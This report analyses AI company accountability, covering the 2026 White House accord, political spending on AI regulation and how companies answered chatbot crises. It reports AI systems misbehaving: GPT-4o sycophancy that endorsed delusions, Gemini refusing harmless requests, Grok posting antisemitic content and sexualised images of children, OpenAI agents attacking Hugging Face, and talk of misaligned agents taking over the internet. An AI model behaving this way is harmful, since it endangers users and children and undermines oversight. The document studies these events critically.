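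Transluce is banned from publishing results about internal-only models, whether the results are good or bad, so readers can infer nothing from its silence. These models have also not yet gone through pre-release checks. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI but is not as independent of it as a regulator would be.

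### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

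Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be specific, suited to the company making them, and verifiable by the public. They call a promise specific if it states both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. The signatories' own accounts of the accord's promise of outside scrutiny suggest little progress since then. Anthropic describes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI describes an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce would both satisfy that wording, although they differ greatly in what the evaluators can see and publish.

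Auditors outside the companies have begun to define how audits differ in the assurance they provide. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The framework sets out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. If an accord had required a particular level, companies would have found it much harder to satisfy with a narrow audit.

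The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories included firms that hardly develop models. Five of the accord's six signatories are best known for building or deploying large models. The sixth, Nvidia, also trains models but earns most of its money from chips, and a promise about chips would have to cover different things, such as who may buy them.

Whether the public can verify the accord will depend largely on how much the auditors may publish, which the companies negotiate with auditors they have chosen. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, whereas in 2023 the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done about each part of it and what they would have done anyway. For the accord, that report would be due at the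 end of March 2027.

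## Company warnings about AI compared with lobbying and political spending

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic has kept building more capable models, and it sold shares to the public about two months after the essay appeared. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also warned of catastrophe while continuing to build. Critics and defenders explain this in several ways, each with different implications for how a company will behave when legislators try to restrict it.

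### Why a company might warn about its own product

The simplest explanation is that the executives believe what they say. Amodei makes the best case for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he began working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He argues that others will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company can reduce the danger by developing safeguards that competitors copy to attract the same staff and customers. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it can sincerely warn about AI and still work there. But the same reasoning also supports the profitable choice, and nobody can check the percentages. Every developer can use it to justify its own work, although they can't all be more careful than average.

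Others think AI companies use the warnings to advertise their products. Altman accused Anthropic of this when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and Quartz read an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". Fortune (2026) suggested that predictions of mass automation may help justify some AI companies' valuations. Investors can also take a warning that the next model could replace whole professions as a sign of how much it might earn. Consumer-protection agencies can ask advertisers for evidence to support claims about their products, but hardly anyone asks AI companies to prove their warnings.

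A third group suspects the companies of wanting rules that only large firms can afford. If a law required audits costing $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, accused Anthropic in 2025 of fear-mongering and trying to monopolise AI. By that November, Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*, and Huang was soon praising its products. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that sincere campaigners and self-interested companies would want the same restrictions, like the Baptists and bootleggers who both gained from Prohibition. He also has an interest, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

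A company may also warn of a risk so that it can later say it did. Cigarette makers benefited from their warnings in 1992, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal law requiring them on packets blocked many claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers. A general warning about AI would protect a developer much less, because a victim's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. This motive is more plausible for the precise warnings in contracts and investor filings than for executives' essays.

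| Explanation | What the company would do if it were true |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Keep warning when it hurts sales, and support rules that bind itself |
| Advertising | Stress the power of its products, and go quiet when customers or voters turn hostile |
| Rules that favour incumbents | Support duties that weigh most on smaller rivals, and resist those that weigh on itself |
| Defence against blame | Put precise warnings in legal documents, and assign responsibility to users or governments |

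More than one of these can be true of the same company, or even of the same person.

### Statements against interest

American courts normally exclude secondhand statements, but when the speaker cannot testify, they admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. A company that calls its own technology dangerous seems to be making such a statement, but whether it is depends on what the company wants done about the danger.

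A company's warning about AI is evidence of what it believes only if acting on the warning would cost it something. Amodei's September essay contains some proposals that meet this standard and some that don't. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little. He also proposed slowing the development of new models, which would cost Anthropic sales if it did so.

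The developer must also expect to lose money by taking the position. Suppose a law would cost a developer $5 billion, but the developer's support makes the law only one percentage point more likely to pass. The expected cost of that support is $50 million, which the developer might easily recover through goodwill among customers and recruits.

### Positions on legislation

Companies have had to take positions on specific legal duties in Europe, California and New York.

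| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code | Signed the code | Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Opposed it | Said after amendments that its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Google and Meta opposed it; Elon Musk personally supported it |
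| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Endorsed it | Meta called it a positive step after the governor signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Praised the version that matched California's | Backed it | Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, campaigned against its sponsor |

OpenAI's record is the least consistent with its warnings. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that developers of large language models should need a licence. According to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, he has since retreated from the idea. A month after his testimony, *Time* magazine published a document in which OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This position was reasonable, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on its use, but it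 is hard to reconcile with licensing models for their capabilities.

SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties of the three state bills. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them if their carelessness led to a disaster. Lapowsky reports that OpenAI's opposition surprised some longtime staff, who thought the bill fairly mild. After the company's strategy chief told employees they could sign an open letter supporting the bill, a group of them did. Anthropic supported the bill hesitantly, and only after legislators had accepted several of its amendments.

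SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble it. Anthropic's endorsement of these laws is weak evidence of sincerity because it already published a safety framework and would have to change little to comply. The Decoder reports that Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Such an agency could stop Anthropic's own products, so this proposal is much closer to a statement against interest. It still poses only a modest risk to Anthropic while Congress shows little sign of passing it.

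The state laws do little to support the suspicion that companies want rules that exclude small rivals. SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, so start-ups avoid most of the burden. The suspicion is more plausible for a federal licensing or testing agency, because a large company could meet its requirements more easily than a start-up and might help write its standards.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. A few days later Altman said the company would welcome a federal framework with consistent requirements, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Whether this means more regulation or less depends on what would happen to state laws. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override state laws (pre-emption). In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to relieve developers of state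 AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Amodei wants any federal law to be "primarily a floor", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Two companies can therefore both call for national rules while asking for opposite changes. A weak national law that cancelled SB 53 would leave Californians with fewer protections than they have now.

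### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to pass their own |
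| Main AI donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million; Amodei personally, $1 million |
| Reported fundraising | About $125 million | $80 million by September |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race for Congress | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Most of the donor figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and the Public First total comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's gifts went to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge says Anthropic required that the money not be spent on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that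 pays for a group's other work lets it raise election money from other donors.

The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores, a state legislator and a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By Sledge's count, the two sides spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their total spending in the primaries. The table includes slightly higher figures for the race from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation.

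Leading the Future rarely tells voters what it wants. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026) describes a plan, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, to run ads on whatever subjects voters care about, even if the ads never mention AI. The group ran ads accusing Bores of "enabling ICE", the US immigration enforcement agency, because he once worked for the data company Palantir. Bores says he left Palantir over its contract with that agency. Lapowsky notes that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale funds Leading the Future. Voters who saw only the ads could not have known that the dispute was about AI.

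Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

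Andreessen's spending is consistent with his public statements, since his 2023 essay dismissed the idea that AI would kill humanity. Brockman's is harder to defend, because in September 2026 he signed the White House accord, which commits OpenAI to work with independent auditors, while a group he had funded was supporting candidates who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. He wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and someone can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state ones. But Congress has passed no such law, so blocking state laws would leave developers with fewer binding duties in the meantime.

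OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Altman said in June that he planned no political donations in 2026, although *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026) also quotes him as saying "we have to be able to fight back" against competitors' money. But Lapowsky reports that the organisers of the super PAC, Leading the Future, created it with input from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. Brockman's fortune also depends on OpenAI's success, so the distinction between his interests and the company's is mainly legal.

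Some OpenAI staff disagreed with Brockman and together promised over $200,000 to an opposing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman told employees in a June message that Leading the Future had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. The Brockmans never paid the second $25 million that Leading the Future had announced.

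Anthropic's spending matches its stated policy, but it isn't much of a sacrifice. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in 2026, so $40 million was about 0.004% of its value. Anthropic also gains if Congress leaves in place state laws that it already finds easy to obey. However, its support for stricter rules on its own models is evidence that it isn't acting only out of self-interest.

### The people who manage the message

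Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He defended President Clinton during the scandals of the 1990s, fought local housing rules on behalf of the rental company Airbnb, and helped set up the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. He also co-wrote a book on damage control whose seventh commandment is "Respond with Overwhelming Force". When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Lehane advised him. Lehane joined the company in early 2024 and took charge of its global policy that August.

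In a talk that Lapowsky quotes, Lehane said critics should have to "pay some type of price" for attacking, at least by having their motives exposed. Coombs recommends attacking the accuser mainly in response to false rumours. Attacking the accuser is a poor response to a true accusation, because a critic's funding has no bearing on whether a company ran its safety tests.

OpenAI has used aggressive methods during Lehane's tenure, though his role in them is uncertain. While trying to restructure as a for-profit company, it served subpoenas on several non-profits that opposed the plan. It served one at the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the group Encode, demanding his communications with Elon Musk, including any about SB 53. Calvin called this an attempt to intimidate supporters of a law that would bind OpenAI. The company called the subpoenas routine and said its legal team, not Lehane,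 was responsible.

OpenAI has also allied with critics. When the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on AI and child safety, OpenAI proposed a less extensive one. Common Sense first called OpenAI's proposal a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", then joined the company in proposing a combined measure. OpenAI's spokesperson called the result the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country, but some other child-safety groups have criticised it.

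Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, does not appear to think that frightening people sells AI. In April 2026, after an NBC News poll found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, Fortune quoted him as saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible". A month later, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he warned that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they shared the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil revenue. So by 2026, the theory that AI warnings are a form of advertising fits OpenAI poorly, at least as an account of what Lehane wanted. Amodei kept issuing warnings as public opinion worsened, but Anthropic sells largely to businesses, so voters' dislike of AI may hurt it less.

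Other companies have hired marketers rather than political operatives. Microsoft AI recruited Andréa Mallard from Pinterest as its marketing chief, and Nvidia appointed its first chief marketing officer, Alison Wagonfeld, around the same time. According to Digiday, these hires suggest that product demonstrations are no longer enough to explain AI to the public. Outside the companies, Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has used social media advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard.

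### The September calls to slow down

In his September essay, published after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei said AI had begun to speed up its own development. He asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had made a similar request to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They signed as individuals, without committing their employers to anything.

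Replies to the essay varied. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said it need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he had launched xAI a few months after signing a call for a pause in 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay and, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, linked it to his own plan for a body that would test models before release. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but said a handful of entities must not control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

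A company's agreement to a joint slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so a company that was slightly ahead could expect to stay ahead. President Trump rejected the idea, which made it less likely that anyone would have to keep the promise. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser, questioned Amodei's motives, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations people have offered. The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits Amodei's explanation, because the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier.

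Delays that a company imposes on itself are better evidence. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks in August, but only after its own agents had caused a crisis, when even a careless company might have paused. The newsletter AI Central reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, later said the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot", and that its commercial products kept running.

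In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic leads its rivals by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. Unlike the September proposal, the delay did not depend on anyone else slowing down. Amodei announced it after the share sale, so it could not have raised the offering price. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors.

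Critics who share Amodei's fears think someone with those fears should sacrifice more. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that its Race to the Top also draws competitors into a race to build superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei's own September figure partly supports these critics. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about an eighth of a year. He answers that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

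Outsiders know of the six-week delay only because Anthropic announced it. Companies often postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software, and an executive could describe such a delay as caution. The METR team inside Anthropic could check whether this happened by reviewing the company's original training schedule and the reasons staff gave at the time for changing it.

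## Case reports: chatbot and image-generator crises, 2023 to early 2026

A company can choose when to warn about AI or announce a delay, but when its product fails in public, it has to decide quickly whether to respond. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted the official responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm and near misses involving AI. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents. Its editors had been tagging official responses since 2023, and 48 incidents had at least one. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since tagging began had drawn a response.

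The database defines a response as a public acknowledgement from whoever built or ran the system, but by the researchers' reading only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses fit that definition. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. In these official responses, the companies said they intended to learn, but not what they had learned or what they would do differently. Many of the other reports described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted. Some quoted spokespeople whom journalists had contacted, and these spokespeople often blamed a user or supplier.

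Richards and colleagues conclude that accountability is no more likely when there is an identifiable culprit. The organisation that built the system also ran it in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Most of that gap comes from incidents in which nobody knows who built or ran the system, which make up 29% of the tagged incidents but 9% of the whole database. Most of these involve anonymous deepfakes, and the responses came from other people. When incidents with unknown builders or operators are excluded, the two shares are about 50% and 47%. The data therefore support the claim that being easy to identify doesn't make a company more likely to respond, but they don't show that it makes a company less likely to.

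All these figures describe the database better than they describe the industry. The database relies on news reports, almost all in English, so it favours surprising and controversial events. A handful of people have also submitted hundreds of reports each. If a company wrote privately to an injured customer, or issued a statement that nobody submitted, the database would record no response. The seven cases below have the opposite bias, because journalists covered them so heavily that the companies could hardly avoid answering.

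### Google's images of people

In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Within three weeks users were sharing pictures of racially diverse Nazis and complaining that Gemini often left out white people or refused to draw them. In its first statement, on X, Google acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical images. As Richards and colleagues point out, the statement contained no apology and defended the wide range of people as generally a good thing, which is a justification in Coombs's terms.

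Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, such as a specific historical scene. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Besides apologising and taking corrective action, Raghavan tried to contain the damage by stressing that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine and recommending the search engine for reliable information.

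Raghavan explained what was wrong with the model but not how it had passed Google's checks, even though a picture of a 1940s German soldier is a fairly obvious thing to test. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came closer to explaining this in a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed. He called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more robust testing, which implies that the old ones had failed. The public learned this only because reporters obtained the note.

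Anyone with an account could confirm that Gemini had stopped generating images of people, but the repair was harder to follow. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a few days later that he hoped the feature would return within weeks, but Google began restoring it only at the end of August, first for paying subscribers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the fix had proved difficult or Google had become more careful. Raghavan declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce something offensive, which was honest but also meant that Google couldn't be caught breaking such a promise.

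### OpenAI's over-flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with nearly everything, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday Sam Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

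OpenAI then published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* late on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback from users | Several changes that looked good separately, including a new training reward based on users' ratings, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check |
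| Testing | Not discussed | OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy; some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Decision to release | Not discussed | OpenAI went ahead despite the testers' doubts because trial users liked the model |
| Promises | Better training, more guardrails, more control for users | Let behaviour problems block a release, even when the numbers look good; announce even subtle updates |

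OpenAI's first explanation made the problem look like an accident. The second showed that it was a preventable crisis, because people inside the company had noticed something wrong and managers had overruled them, which OpenAI called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act, and OpenAI conceded this as well.

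OpenAI's admission about the testers is good evidence of candour, since outsiders would probably not have found out, and a company that only wanted to limit the blame could have stopped after the first post. But the admission carried fairly little risk, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the update and nobody was publicly suing over it. Outsiders have also not seen the testers' notes, only OpenAI's summary that something felt "slightly off".

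In August 2025, OpenAI included sycophancy scores in the system card for GPT-5, which did much better than GPT-4o. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, but critics can use the scores to track part of the repair from one release to the next. They can't see whether a tester's doubts would now stop a release.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

By July 2025 xAI had explained two embarrassing incidents with its chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on X. Czopek (2025) reported in PolitiFact that in February users discovered Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt,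 the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to respond. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes on X. That evening the Grok account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", and about an hour later it said xAI was removing them. Neither X nor xAI replied to reporters, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Because both statements came from Grok's own account, readers could not easily tell whether a person at xAI had written or approved them.

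Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which shifted much of the blame to the people who had provoked it. On Saturday xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". According to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, the company explained that an update had made Grok imitate the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI quoted the faulty instructions, said it had removed the code, and reactivated Grok's public account the same day.

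This was the most specific account of a fault that any of the companies gave in the first week of a crisis, and it no longer included Musk's excuse. But xAI attributed the problem to "deprecated code", as if the content of the instructions did not matter. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which is close to what Musk had publicly asked for. xAI did not say who had written the instructions or whether anyone had reviewed them, though it had promised such reviews in May. Either the review did not cover this code or the reviewers let it through. Under Coombs's theory, a third incident in five months would count as preventable whatever its technical cause.

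The promise to publish the prompts was more useful, because it allowed The Verge to report the "politically incorrect" instruction the day before the posts appeared.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that this apparently broke xAI's policy. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

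X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of criticism. It warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, but it did not apologize for Grok or announce a fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Users had asked for the images, but a company can also be responsible for what it permits, and X's owner had supplied both the tool that made the images and the site that displayed them.

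On 9 January the Grok account said that only paying subscribers could now create images. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that payment details would do little to identify abusers, because people can give false information. On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images, according to Lawfare. His denial was narrow, since much of the complaint was about children in minimal or transparent clothing. The same day, DW reported, X said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

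Nine reporters tested that claim for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) by asking Grok for sexualized images, often explaining that the subject had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) five days later, a fall that could be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests, so xAI could not plausibly say that existing technology was unable to prevent such images.

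The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, another version of the Reuters report, adds that Grok's public account had stopped producing the same flood of images. X's statement about "the Grok account" was therefore largely accurate, but readers would have been wrong to apply it to the whole chatbot.

Regulators were slower than reporters. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of X on 12 January and welcomed the new measures three days later. In October Ofcom said it had yet to decide whether X had complied with the law, and that gaps in the law had kept it from investigating images made in the standalone Grok service. But it had persuaded SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, to restrict that service for British users. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test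 for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, written for staff and contractors, on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It classed romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said such conversations should never have been allowed.

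Meta was correcting the document while denying that the text reflected its real policy. The denial is hard to accept, because Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. If the passages contradicted other Meta policies, the company still had to explain how so many people had approved them, and it did not. It also declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders could not confirm the correction.

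An earlier dispute made Meta's position worse. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured. The leaked rules suggest that the problem lay partly in what Meta had told its staff to permit. Without the leak, Meta's April explanation would have been hard to rebut.

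Meta's later changes were easier to check, because a journalist could test them by opening an account as a teenager. At the end of August it said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance. In October it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

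### Suicides, condolences and legal defences

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023. The service lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, and in October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for wrongful death. Character.AI wrote on X that it was "heartbroken", offered the family its deepest condolences, and pointed to new safety features.

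Three months later, Character.AI's lawyers asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment covered the chatbots' words because the public has a right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

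Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before the over-flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed. His parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI said it was deeply saddened and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September.

In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed it at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of the product. It cited its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family alleges that the chatbot also discouraged him from confiding in them.

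Offering condolences while contesting liability in court does not prove hypocrisy, because a company can be sorry about a death without being responsible for it, and lawyers who leave out a defence may lose the chance to use it later. But the condolences are almost useless as evidence, because nearly any company would offer them. They are also legally safe, since California's rules of evidence prevent a family from using an expression of sympathy after an accident as an admission of liability, though the rules do not protect a statement of fault.

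OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations is more informative, since the family's lawyers could use it. It also makes the argument about misuse less persuasive. OpenAI knew about this weakness and knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, so it could have foreseen that a distressed teenager might break its terms of use. Whether that makes the company liable is for a court to decide.

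Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. States have also sued. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over the My AI chatbot in Snapchat, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. Consumer protection cases test a company's public statements more directly than wrongful-death cases do, because they can depend on whether the company misled people about safety, while wrongful-death cases depend mainly on what caused the death.

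### Speed, candour and recovery

| Crisis | First public answer | Cause the company admitted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images | Within days | Faulty tuning; Pichai's note implied faulty launch processes | That Gemini had stopped drawing people |
| GPT-4o flattery | Three days after the rollout began | Faulty training, missing tests and a bad decision | The model's behaviour; later, OpenAI's own scores |
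| Grok's antisemitic posts | Same day | Faulty instructions, but not who wrote them | The published prompts |
| Grok's sexualised images | After nearly a week | None in its first response; it blamed users | Whether Grok still complied |
| Meta's rules | Same day as the report | "Erroneous" text, but not how staff approved it | Chatbots' replies to teenage accounts, but not the revised rules |
| Character.AI | Around the time of the lawsuit | None | That the company had closed open-ended chat to declared minors |
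| OpenAI and Raine | Same day as the lawsuit | Safeguards weaken in long conversations; denied causing the death | The parental controls |

How quickly a company responded was a poor guide to how candid it was. The Grok account replied within hours in July but explained very little, while OpenAI gave its best explanation more than a week after the rollout began. Response time is also hard to measure fairly, because outsiders know when a story broke but not when the company first learned of the problem. Meta, for example, received Reuters' questions before the story was published.

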